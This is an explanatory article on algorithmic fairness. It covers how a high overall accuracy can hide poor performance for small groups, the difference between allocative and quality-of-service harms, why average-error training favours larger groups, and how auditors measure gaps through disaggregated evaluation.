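# When an accurate model serves some groups worse: finding, explaining and reducing gaps in prediction quality

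## How an average hides a group, and the two kinds of harm that follow

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and returns an answer, such as which language a sentence is in, whether two photographs show the same person, or how likely a patient is to fall ill. Developers build most such models by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match a large set of past examples. They then test the model on new examples and usually report a single number, the overall accuracy, which is the share of cases the model gets right. Because every case counts equally, this number can be high even when the model often fails for a small group of people who share a dialect, a skin tone or an age. Computer scientists call the study of such differences algorithmic fairness.

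Suppose a service has 1,000 users who make one request each. Nine hundred belong to a larger group, for whom the model is right 97% of the time, and a hundred belong to a smaller group, for whom it is right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 75% = 94.8%

The developer now trains a new version, which scores 98% for the larger group and 70% for the smaller one:

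0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

A team that chooses between versions on overall accuracy will release the new one, because it makes 48 errors and the old one made 52. Errors in the larger group fell from 27 to 18, but errors in the smaller group rose from 25 to 30. The smaller group is a tenth of the users and now has well over half of the errors. Its members used to be about eight times as likely as other users to get a wrong answer, and are now fifteen times as likely.

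The smaller a group is, the less its losses affect the average. With a split of 90 to 10, a one-point gain for the larger group cancels a nine-point loss for the smaller, so the new version could have fallen to 66% for the smaller group and still matched the old version's average. If the smaller group were 1% of users, a one-point gain for the larger group would cancel a 99-point loss for the smaller. The usual way of training a model involves the same trade-off, because it minimizes mean error on the training data.

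An auditor can also work out from the headline figure alone how bad things could be. If the overall accuracy is A and a group makes up a share w of the test cases, that group's own accuracy can be as low as

(A − (1 − w)) / w

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The floor corresponds to a model that makes all its mistakes inside the one group. For an overall accuracy of 95% and a group of 10%, the floor is 50%. For a group of 5% it is zero, which means that a model can be 95% accurate and wrong about every single member of the group. Real gaps seldom come near the floor, but it does show how little a headline figure rules out.

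### The basic error measures

An audit can start by counting right and wrong answers for each group, but it also has to separate the different kinds of mistake. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. A "yes" means "will default", and the bank refuses the loan.

- Group: people who share a demographic trait or a combination of traits. Example: women under 25.
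- Label: the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, which may differ from the truth of interest. Example: the bank's files show "defaulted" or "repaid" for every loan it made, and nothing at all for the people it turned away.
- Threshold: the score above which the system answers "yes". Example: the bank refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%.
- False positive: a wrong "yes". Example: the bank refuses someone who would have repaid.
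- False negative: a wrong "no". Example: the bank lends to someone who then defaults.
- Base rate: how common the predicted condition is in a group. Example: 10 in every 100 applicants under 25 default, against 5 in every 100 older ones.
- Calibration: agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Example: of the applicants to whom the model gives a 20% chance of default, about 20 in every 100 do default.

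A gap is a difference between groups in any stated measure of this sort. Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the groups, which is 30% in the new version above.

The false positive rate is the number of wrong refusals divided by the number of people who would have repaid. Dividing by everyone the bank refused gives a different figure, and readers of audits easily confuse the two. The false negative rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the model misses. If the bank lowers the threshold, it refuses more applicants, so false positives go up and false negatives go down.

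Base rates can flatter a model as well. Where 10% of applicants default, a program that answers "no" to everybody is 90% accurate and has never caught a defaulter. And two groups with exactly the same accuracy can have very different experiences, as in these invented figures for the bank:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 100 |
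| False positives (good applicants refused) | 10 | 70 |
| False negatives (defaulters accepted) | 70 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| False negative rate | 70% | 10% |
| Share of applicants refused | 4% | 16% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but the bank turns away seventy people in group B who would have repaid a loan, compared with ten in group A. Most of the model's mistakes about group B deny an applicant a loan, while most of its mistakes about group A lose the bank money.

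Real systems show the same pattern, though less neatly. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) reports on a classifier with an overall accuracy of 75.47%, a false positive rate of 28.42% and a false negative rate of 21.04%. The false positive rate ranged from about 20% to 35% across racial groups and from about 25% to 46% across age groups. The false negative rate ranged from 11% to almost 50% across age groups. Alsayed gives these ranges without group sizes, so chance in the smaller groups may explain part of the spread, though probably not all of it, which the ranges alone can't confirm.

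Calibration is the measure people most often mistake for a guarantee of equal treatment. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025), the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

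Both can be true at once, as a simple example shows. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, and in each of two groups 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 20% of the people with a low score do. The tool is perfectly calibrated for both groups. In one group of 1,000, half the people get the high score. Of these 500, 200 do not reoffend, and neither do 400 of those with the low score, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 600, or 33%. In the other group of 1,000, only 200 people get the high score. Eighty of them do not reoffend, and neither do 640 of those with the low score, so the false positive rate is 80 out of 720, or 11%. The groups' base rates are 40% and 28%, and that difference is enough to make the false positive rate three times as high in the first group. Kong sees the dispute as fundamentally moral. ProPublica objected to an unequal burden of error, Northpointe defended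 treating equal scores alike, and a more exact measurement would not have changed either position.

### Where the two harms come from

An error rate measures how often a system fails a group, but not what those failures do to people. The vocabulary for describing those effects dates from 2017, when Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented *The Problem With Bias* with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. The paper's subtitle contrasted "allocative" harms with "representational" ones. Crawford brought the distinction to a much larger audience that year in a keynote at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

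An allocative harm arises "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as Crawford put it in a keynote quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Her example was a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. A representational harm arises when a system reinforces a group's low standing, whether or not anyone loses a resource. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned almost nothing but men. The technology publisher Packt adds in its summary of the keynote that allocation happens at a definite moment of decision and is easy to count, which may be why engineers took up the idea of allocative harm so readily.

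Plain bad performance fits neither half very well. A phone that often fails to recognise its owner's face has not refused her a job or a loan, and it has not spread a stereotype either. Crawford's own scheme put this kind of failure on the representational side: it included an item called "recognition", which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) explains as an algorithm's inaccuracy in recognition tasks. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, did much the same. They sorted 146 papers on bias in language software by the harm that each one had in view, and filed differences in system performance between social groups under representational harm. (They also found that 30 of the papers gave allocation as a motive and that only four proposed any way to measure or reduce it.)

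Also in May 2020, Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020) classified this harm differently. It introduced a free toolkit for measuring how a model treats different groups, and it listed failure to provide "the same quality of service" as a harm separate from unfair allocation. Its example was a face recognition system that does not consistently recognise people with particular skin tones. Hanna Wallach co-wrote the 2017 paper, the survey and the white paper, so even the people who drew up the categories had not settled how to classify this harm.

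Later writers disagree about whom to credit for the term. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of how computing researchers describe harm, attribute it to the white paper. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) traces it to Crawford's keynote. Reports of the keynote from the time mention only two kinds of harm, so the white paper is the more likely source of the separate category, though people were clearly already making the complaint.

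Microsoft had a practical reason to want the category. Microsoft (2022) cites a March 2020 academic study that found speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. The company reviewed its pre-release testing and concluded that it had not covered the variety of people's speech. It hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more recordings. A transcription product allocates nothing by itself, so a policy that covered only the allocation of loans, jobs and the like would not have addressed these errors.

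The policy that came out of this gives each harm its own goal and tests. Microsoft (2022), in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, applies the quality-of-service goal wherever groups might get a different quality of service and the company could remedy that by building the system differently. For each measure they use, teams must write down any minimum performance that every group must reach and the largest difference between groups that they will accept. The allocation goal covers systems whose outputs directly affect resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. For these systems, the team sets a limit on the difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity.

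These tests can disagree. In the invented loan figures, accuracy is the same for both groups, so a quality-of-service test based on accuracy would find no problem. An allocation test would find one, because the bank refuses 4% of one group and 16% of the other. Conversely, a bank could equalize the refusal rates by refusing applicants in group A more or less at random, and it would then pass the allocation test even though its errors had got worse. A difference in rates is also only a sign of allocation harm, which means wrongly giving or withholding something. Two groups' rates may differ because their base rates do. Microsoft's standard allows for this by asking teams to document any "justifiable factors" behind a difference that remains, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides what is justifiable.

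Fairlearn's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, pairs allocation harm with demographic parity, the requirement that a model answer "yes" at the same rate for every group. It defines a quality-of-service harm as one that can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". For this harm it suggests a ceiling on each group's average error, and it recommends comparing false positive and false negative rates to check for both harms. The guide says the toolkit concentrates on these two harms because they are the easiest to measure, so their prominence in audits is partly a matter of convenience. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, report that the project has been governed independently of Microsoft since 2021, so the pairing is no longer one company's convention. *The Generative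 AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also puts the two harms under separate headings.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* identifies three harms from poor service: a feeling of exclusion, extra work, and the loss of the benefit the product was supposed to bring. The extra work is the easiest to overlook. One user of voice technology told researchers, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." Speech modified in this way is easier to recognise, so the error rate in the company's logs falls, but that rate doesn't measure the speaker's added effort.

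### One misheard word, two uses

The same model can cause both kinds of harm, depending on how it is used. A woman dictates a note to her phone, and the speech recogniser writes "fifty" where she said "fifteen". She sees the mistake and corrects it. If this happens much more often to speakers of her dialect than to others, they are getting poor service. If an employer uses the same recogniser, with the same error rate, to transcribe her recorded job interview, she can't correct the mistakes because she never sees the transcript. A scoring program grades it, and the errors can push her application below the cutoff and lose her the job.

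*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* uses job application videos as its example of poor service leading to allocation harm, and later research supports parts of that sequence. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested whether errors in automatic subtitles change viewers' opinion of a speaker. To vary only the accent, the researchers laid an AI-generated American voice over talks that the speaker had recorded in an Indian accent. Subtitle errors lowered viewers' opinion of both the speaker and the content. Kim and colleagues had earlier found no such effect, but they had not held the speaker's appearance and delivery constant, so the newer result deserves more weight. However, its viewers were judging talks, so applying the result to job applicants is an inference.

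*Invisible Filters* (2025) comes closer to hiring, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers had language models score transcripts of interviews with job seekers in Britain and India, and the British group scored higher on every measure. The transcripts came from OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser that can do worse on non-Western accents. The researchers checked 30% of them by hand and found that most errors were in names and did not change the substance of an answer. Subtler errors may still have contributed to the gap, but it could as well have arisen in the scoring, or from how familiar the two groups were with that style of interview. An auditor who measured only the recogniser might therefore have cleared the system, and one who measured only the final scores might have told the developer to fix the wrong part. The study did not follow anyone through to a hiring decision,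 and none of these experiments tested whether misheard words lead to lost jobs, though that is plausible.

One person can also suffer both harms at once. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviewers, one applicant described hiding an accent as stressful work, and found it even more frustrating to know that the accent might be the biggest obstacle to getting the job. That effort is a quality-of-service harm whatever the outcome. If the applicant also loses the job because of the accent, that is an allocation harm. The Fairlearn guide notes that harms are not mutually exclusive, so an auditor who finds one has reason to keep looking for others.

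Much of the difficulty in telling quality-of-service harms from allocation harms comes from timing. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* observes that a quality-of-service harm usually occurs when the system produces its output, whereas an allocation harm may come later and involve a human reviewer. A laboratory test of a speech recogniser can therefore detect poor service but reveals very little about who gets hired. The word "directly" in Microsoft's standard raises the same difficulty. A general transcription service is not an employment product, and whether its transcripts directly affect anyone's employment depends on the customer who buys it. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the company to tell customers which groups may receive performance below its targets. Customers are then left to work out how those shortfalls will affect a hiring process.

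The kind of harm an error does depends on how the system is used, so an audit of the model alone cannot identify it. Auditors can usually identify it by asking who bears the error, what they lose, and whether they can try again or go elsewhere.

The person harmed by an error is often not the person using the system. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes a doctor's accented speech and writes the wrong dose, the patient suffers. When police search a database of faces, the software may wrongly match a man who has never used it. Fairlearn calls such people indirect stakeholders, and comparing error rates across users can miss the harm to them. For example, an audit of medical dictation that groups errors by the doctor's dialect will show which doctors get poor service, but not which patients are harmed.

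Which error hurts people depends on what the model predicts and how the prediction is used. When a lender predicts default, a false positive denies an applicant a loan, but in a programme that offers extra care to patients at high risk, a false negative leaves someone without help. The severity of the effect also matters. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) starts from Joel Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake. On this view, merely unpleasant experiences are not harms, and a single misheard note hardly counts as one. However, Microsoft's white paper points out that minor failures add up and can leave people feeling singled out, which fits what users of voice products report. Diberardino and colleagues also distinguish harms from wrongs. A false result in cancer screening can harm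 a patient without wronging her, if the clinicians acted on the evidence and followed good practice. The harm still calls for a remedy, but it does not by itself show that anyone is at fault.

The chance to retry is the main thing that keeps poor service from turning into something worse. Someone dictating a note can repeat the word, type it, or switch to another product. A job applicant assessed from an automatic transcript may get only one attempt, and if several employers license the same speech recogniser, applying elsewhere means facing it again. A right to appeal to a person would help if applicants knew they had something to appeal against, but a rejected applicant who has never seen the transcript does not know this.

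## Why training for low average error favours the larger group

In the invented service with 1,000 users, the smaller group lost accuracy when a team chose between two finished models by overall accuracy. Training repeats the same kind of choice in small steps. An algorithm measures the model's errors on the training examples, changes the model slightly in whatever direction lowers their average, and does this many thousands of times. This is called empirical risk minimization or, more plainly, average-error training. A loss is a number for how bad one answer is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the square of the distance between the predicted and true values. A group's risk is the average loss of its members.

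For two groups that make up shares w_A and w_B of the data, the overall risk is

R = w_A × R_A + w_B × R_B

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum for any number of groups. If a training step changes the risks of two groups by ΔR_A and ΔR_B, it changes the overall risk by w_A × ΔR_A + w_B × ΔR_B, so a given change in a group's risk counts in proportion to that group's share of the training data. If a tenth of a product's users speak a dialect but only a fiftieth of the training recordings contain it, the dialect's weight is one fiftieth.

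When a model is trained for low average error, a group's small share of the data leads to a gap only if what suits one group is also wrong for the other. If one model is the best available for both groups, it is also the best on average, whatever their shares.

### Two examples of a shared rule

Suppose a device leaves the factory with a dial at one fixed setting. The right setting is −1 for group A, which is 90% of the buyers, and +1 for group B, which is the other 10%. The loss is the square of the distance between the factory setting and the right one. (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use groups at −1 and +1 for a related purpose.) For a setting s, the average loss is

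0.9 × (s + 1)² + 0.1 × (s − 1)²

which is lowest at s = −0.8.

| Setting | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

At the setting with the lowest average loss, B's loss is 81 times A's. A setting of 0 would give the groups equal losses and cut B's by more than two thirds, but the average would nearly triple.

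The best setting is −0.8 rather than −1 because squared loss grows faster the further a person is from the dial. Each member of B is nine times as far away as each member of A, so a small move of the dial changes their loss nine times as much, which exactly offsets A's ninefold advantage in numbers. If the loss were the plain distance, a small move would change each person's loss by the same amount however far away they were, and the best setting would be −1, with no loss for A and a loss of 2 for B. The choice of loss function therefore affects how much a small group counts, and developers often make that choice for mathematical convenience.

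The second example has only right and wrong answers. A college uses a test score to predict which applicants are ready for a course. Group B, a tenth of the applicants, comes from a region that sets an easier version of the test, so readiness begins at 60 for them and at 50 for everyone else. In both groups the scores run evenly from 0 to 100. If the college must use a single cutoff, it has these options:

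| Shared cutoff | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| 55 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% | 91% |

Each point added to the cutoff corrects the decision for 1% of B and makes it wrong for 1% of A, so overall accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. Training for low average error sets the cutoff at 50. Every mistake is then a false positive in group B, where the college admits one in six of the applicants who aren't ready. This would happen even if group B were only slightly smaller than group A. With shares of 51% and 49%, the most accurate cutoff would still be 50 and B would still have all the errors.

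Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, prove a general limit of this kind for models that predict a quantity. They measure the distance between the two groups' true outcomes (roughly, the average shift needed to make one group's values match the other's) and subtract the distance between the model's predictions for the two groups, measured the same way. If the remainder D is positive, the two groups' squared errors must add up to at least D²/2. In the dial example, the right settings are 2 apart and the factory settings are 0 apart, so the two losses must total at least 2. The equal-loss setting reaches that minimum. Under average-error training, most of the error falls on the smaller group.

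A model trained for the lowest overall error doesn't always have a gap when the groups' outcomes differ, although Chi and colleagues also say that a gap is inevitable. If the model's features predict perfectly in both groups, there is no gap, however different the outcomes are. Their proof sets an upper limit on the gap, which can't show that a gap must exist.

### When the conflict disappears

Suppose the college adds to its records which version of the test each applicant sat. The model can now apply a cutoff of 50 to one version and 60 to the other, and both groups' error rates fall to zero. The groups' shares and the training objective have not changed, so the original gap arose because the model was trained for low average error with a rule that could not fit both groups.

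A clue to the right cutoff helps only if it is fairly reliable. Suppose the records hold postcodes instead, and one set covers 80% of group B and 10% of group A. Of 1,000 applicants, 80 from B and 90 from A live there. Group A is still the majority, so the most accurate cutoff for those postcodes is still 50, and group B's error rate stays at 10%. If the same postcodes covered only 5% of group A, or 45 people, the most accurate cutoff there would be 60. B's error rate would fall from 10% to 2%, and A's would rise from zero to 0.5%.

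*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding separate lending models for different groups, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them in hiring. A lender may therefore have to use one model for everyone, even if it knows that the same facts predict default differently in different groups.

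Large neural networks can combine thousands of features and often have the capacity to fit both groups, but capacity doesn't determine what they learn first. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the training loss into a majority part and a minority part, as in the formula above, and proves that when the minority part is small enough, every solution for the full data has a nearby solution that fits the majority alone. At that nearby solution, the majority's pull on the model's parameters is zero and the minority's pull is scaled down by its share of the data, so further progress is slow. For a feature that matters only to a group with 3% of the data, training takes about 33 times as many steps of the same size as it would if the model were trained on that group alone.

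Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in ResNet-18, a standard image recognition network, on a set of pictures in which the minority made up about 3%. They trained it on the majority alone, then on all the data until it had nearly reached its final state. The second stage took 469 passes through the data on average, although it changed the network's weights by only about 0.6%. They describe a few hundred passes as standard for training. An ordinary run includes the minority's examples from the start, so developers should not expect a delay of 469 passes. But the experiment shows how a model can look finished because its average error has stopped falling, while it still has much to learn about a small group.

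Longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem, however. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare the gap in one model trained on everybody with the gap between two models that are each trained on one group. The second gap reflects how hard each group is to predict. They find that the shared model can have the larger gap even when the groups are the same size, that stopping training early can reduce the excess, and that some gaps remain however many parameters the model has. Their theory covers simplified, linear networks, and they tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so it is better evidence that these effects can occur than of how often they do.

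### Too few examples to learn from

A small group can also fare badly, even when there is no conflict, because the model has too few examples to learn its pattern. If the college records which version of the test each applicant sat, it may still set the cutoff for the second version badly if it has seen only five students who sat that version.

Rolf and colleagues give a simple case in which two groups, A and B, share the same relationship between features and outcome, but each has its own baseline. Examples from either group help to estimate the relationship, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline. The error from estimating the baseline is inversely proportional to the number of those examples, so with 900 examples from A and 100 from B, it is nine times as large for B.

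For models in general they propose an approximate rule. If the training data contain n examples, of which n_g come from group g, then

risk of group g ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The constant c is error that more data of the same kind will not reduce, for instance because labels are noisy or features are weak. The exponents p and q set how fast the returns from more data diminish. All five parameters, a, b, c, p and q, can differ between groups.

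Rolf and colleagues fitted the rule to five datasets and found very different exponents. For pictures of animals, p was 0.47, so halving the first term takes a little over four times as many animal pictures. For skin images of patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20, so halving the term takes 32 times as many such images. In a dataset on income, p was 0.018 for women, so halving the term would take more women than have ever lived. The term was already tiny there, so adding examples of women specifically would hardly have mattered.

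These figures are rough, as several of the estimates had margins of error as large as the estimates themselves, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking any of them literally. In one experiment, they fitted the rule to a pilot sample of book reviews in two genres and used it to choose which mix of genres in a larger training set would minimize worst-group error. Over ten repetitions with 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The general pattern, in which each further example from a group helps less than the one before, is much more reliable than any particular exponent.

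Because extra examples bring diminishing returns, giving a smaller group more than its population share of the training data can lower the average error. Suppose groups A and B make up 90% and 10% of the population, the developer has 1,000 training examples, and the first term is 1/n_g for both groups. If the developer samples in proportion to the population, the errors from this term are 1/900 for A and 1/100 for B, and their average, weighted by population share, is 0.0020. With 750 examples from A and 250 from B, A's error rises by 20% to 1/750, B's falls by 60% to 1/250, and the average falls to 0.0016, the lowest possible for 1,000 examples. Rolf and colleagues prove that when groups differ only in size, minimising average error requires sampling the smallest groups above their population shares.

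So a developer who cares only about the average still has a reason to collect more data on small groups. The developer has no such reason to adjust the dial or the shared cutoff in B's favour, because any gain for B raises the average error. Real problems can contain both effects. On the five datasets, the overall error barely changed over a wide range of mixes, while each group's error changed considerably. This suggests that developers can often choose a better mix for the smaller group without raising the average error much.

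More data isn't always better, though. Rolf and colleagues removed the images from a study called SONIC, which were all benign and made up 7,401 of their 16,965 training images of skin. On images from the other sources, the chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

Later work has tried to explain why some groups gain from a larger share of the data and others don't. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave models already trained on a mixed sample a second round of training, keeping the number of examples fixed and varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A larger share didn't help older patients in a set of chest X-rays. It helped a lot with skin images from one source, on which the model was almost 10% less accurate when the second round contained none. Three common explanations failed to predict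 which groups would gain: that the group was rare in the first round, that the model served it badly to begin with, or that positive and negative cases were out of balance.

A group's accuracy tended to depend more on its share of the second round of training data when the model's internal representations of the two groups differed more, among cases with the same right answer. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Because colour is irrelevant to the task, the network did about as well on red digits whether or not the second round included any. The shapes of the digits do matter, and accuracy on digits above five dropped sharply as their share fell. This fits Rolf and colleagues' rule that a group's own examples matter to the extent that other people's can't replace them.

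In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points. Demographic balance may still matter, because most of these experiments retrained only the last layer of a network, and the effects were up to ten times as steep when the researchers retrained all of it. Alloula and colleagues also point out that comparing white and non-white patients can miss differences within either category. Their evidence that separation causes the sensitivity is also weak, because they reduced separation by about 13% in one model whose accuracy had hardly depended on the mix before the change.

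### Why equal numbers need not give equal error

Collecting the same number of examples from each group removes one cause of a gap, but others remain. Fallah and colleagues examine a case in which two groups share one linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Coefficients estimated from a finite sample are slightly wrong. These errors do more harm to a group whose features vary more widely, because the model multiplies each error by the feature's value. If a coefficient is off by 0.1, the squared error rises by 0.01 on average in a group whose feature has a typical size of 1, and by about 0.06 in a group where the typical size is 2.5.

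Fallah and colleagues simulated two groups, each with 30 examples and 15 features. The features were two and a half times as spread out in one group as in the other, and limited data raised that group's error more. When the groups had equally spread features but unequal samples, of 50 and 30, the two errors rose by about the same amount. The model uses the same coefficients for both groups, so an extra example from either can help both. The number of examples per group, which developers often report as evidence of fairness, can therefore be a poor guide to which group's error rises more.

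Chance in the sample can also move error from one group to the other with hardly any effect on the average. Suppose an unrepresentative sample puts the factory dial at −0.76 instead of −0.8. The average loss rises from 0.36 to 0.3616, which few developers would notice. But A's loss rises by 44%, from 0.04 to 0.058, and B's falls from 3.24 to 3.10. When the average loss is near its minimum, the effects of a small change in the model on the two groups nearly cancel in the average. Fallah and colleagues prove this for linear models and derive an approximate version for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. Two training runs can therefore produce models with the same average loss that differ in how well they serve each group.

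Fallah and colleagues also separate two decisions that are easy to confuse: how many examples to collect from a group, and how much weight to give the group's errors in the objective. Collecting more examples from group B gives a better estimate of what suits B, but if the developer then reweights the data to match the population, B's errors still get a tenth of the weight and the dial still ends up near −0.8. Only a change of weight would help B in the dial example, whereas extra data alone would help in the baseline example.

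### When badly served users leave

A company that retrains its model on its users' data can change the groups' shares by how well it serves them. Hashimoto and colleagues model this in rounds. In each round the company trains a model for the lowest average loss on its current users. Some users then leave, more of them in a group with a higher loss, and a fixed number of newcomers from each group joins:

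users next round = users now × fraction who stay + newcomers

The new numbers determine each group's share of the next training set, and with it the group's pull on the next model.

The dial example shows how a small chance difference between equal groups can grow. Suppose the groups are the same size, so the best setting is 0 and each has a loss of 1. At this loss, 37% of users stay (Hashimoto and colleagues use the formula e raised to minus the loss), and 1,000 newcomers join each group in every round. Each group then holds steady at about 1,582 users. Now suppose that by chance there are 1,600 users in A and 1,564 in B. The best setting moves to −0.011, A's loss falls to 0.977 and B's rises to 1.023. A slightly larger share of A stays and a slightly smaller share of B, so the next round has about 1,602 users in A and 1,562 in B. The difference has grown from 36 to 40, and it grows by roughly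 a tenth in each of the first rounds.

A small imbalance tends to grow if the groups' losses respond strongly to a change in shares and if users are quick to leave when their loss rises. It tends to shrink if many users leave every round regardless of loss, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and even out the shares. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal state is unstable if the response of the losses to the shares exceeds a limit. That limit is the fraction of users who leave each round, times the number of groups, divided by the drop in retention per unit of loss. In the dial example, the response is 4 and the limit is about 3.4. If the loss is plain distance instead of squared distance, the best setting jumps all the way to the larger group as soon as the numbers differ, and no pattern of retention can keep the groups equal.

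They also simulated a yes-or-no prediction for two groups. One shared rule worked well for both, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Each group began with 1,000 users. In each round it gained 1,000 newcomers and lost a share of its users equal to its error rate. A group's size therefore tends towards 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 50,000 users at an error rate of 2% but only 2,000 at 50%. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first, and an auditor who tested the system in round 100 would probably have found no gap worth reporting. In most runs, one group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the training data came from it, although it had not started as a minority. A form of robust training kept the groups stable in the same simulation.

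The result depends on how users behave. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people decide independently whether to stay, that a higher loss always means more departures, and that the flow of newcomers stays constant. If word of bad service spread, fewer newcomers would come and the decline would be faster. They also assume that the company trains only on its current users, and keeping old data would slow the loop. There is little direct evidence about departures. Even the autocomplete experiment in the same paper asked people whether they would keep using the system and simulated the rest.

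The loop also requires that people can leave. Patients whose hospital uses a risk score and applicants whose employer uses an automatic transcript usually can't, so the loop describes voluntary products such as voice assistants much better. Even with those products, some badly served users stay and adapt, like the one who told researchers about modifying the way they talk. The company then collects recordings of the modified speech, so its next training set may contain less of the dialect even though no speaker has left.

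## Measuring the gap: choosing groups, measures and sample sizes

To measure a gap, an auditor tests the system on each group separately and compares the results. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that it involves many choices, some of which affect the results. The auditor has to decide which groups to compare, how to find out who belongs to each, which errors to count, how to summarise them, and how many people to test.

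### Choosing the groups

The right groups depend on the purpose of the audit. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of software that flags abusive language. Dialect may have the largest effect on how well the software works, but a legal audit may have to examine legally protected traits, such as race. An audit by race alone would mix speakers of the dialect with people of the same race who don't speak it, which would dilute any gap caused by dialect.

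Checking one trait at a time can miss a gap completely. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. The error rate is 10% for younger women and older men, and 2% for the other two groups. Women and men both average 6%, and so do younger and older people. The fivefold difference in error rates shows up only when people are grouped by both sex and age.

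Combining characteristics, though, quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of 167 in each and perhaps a handful in the rarest. An auditor therefore has to choose in advance a short list of combinations where there is some reason to expect a gap or where errors would do serious harm. For its tests of face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses eight groups, formed from two sexes and four regions of birth (NIST, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, 2025). Each region pools several countries to raise the sample size, but NIST keeps South Asia and East Asia apart because a single Asian group would combine people who look too different.

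### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

An organisation's files contain only the traits that somebody thought to record, and these may not be the ones that affect the model. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) searched for groups instead. The researchers trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, using a collection of 223,228 images with unusually rich records. They then sorted the images into 15 groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts similar items together. The algorithm used a general-purpose image model's representation of each image and the X-ray model's score, but not the correct diagnosis. The researchers fitted the groups on 22,263 images and measured performance on another 22,281.

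| | 15 groups found by the search | 17 groups from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in detection | 7 | 6 |

A search of this kind can easily find gaps that are due to chance. If a model is wrong about 13% of every kind of image, and a program looks through 1,000 groups of 100 images each, chance alone will give the worst group an error rate of about 24%. On new images, that group's rate would fall back to 13%. Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the gaps on images that the search had not used, and by requiring stronger evidence to account for the many comparisons. They also added artificial marks to some X-rays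 to create known groups, and the search separated all the combinations of marks. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

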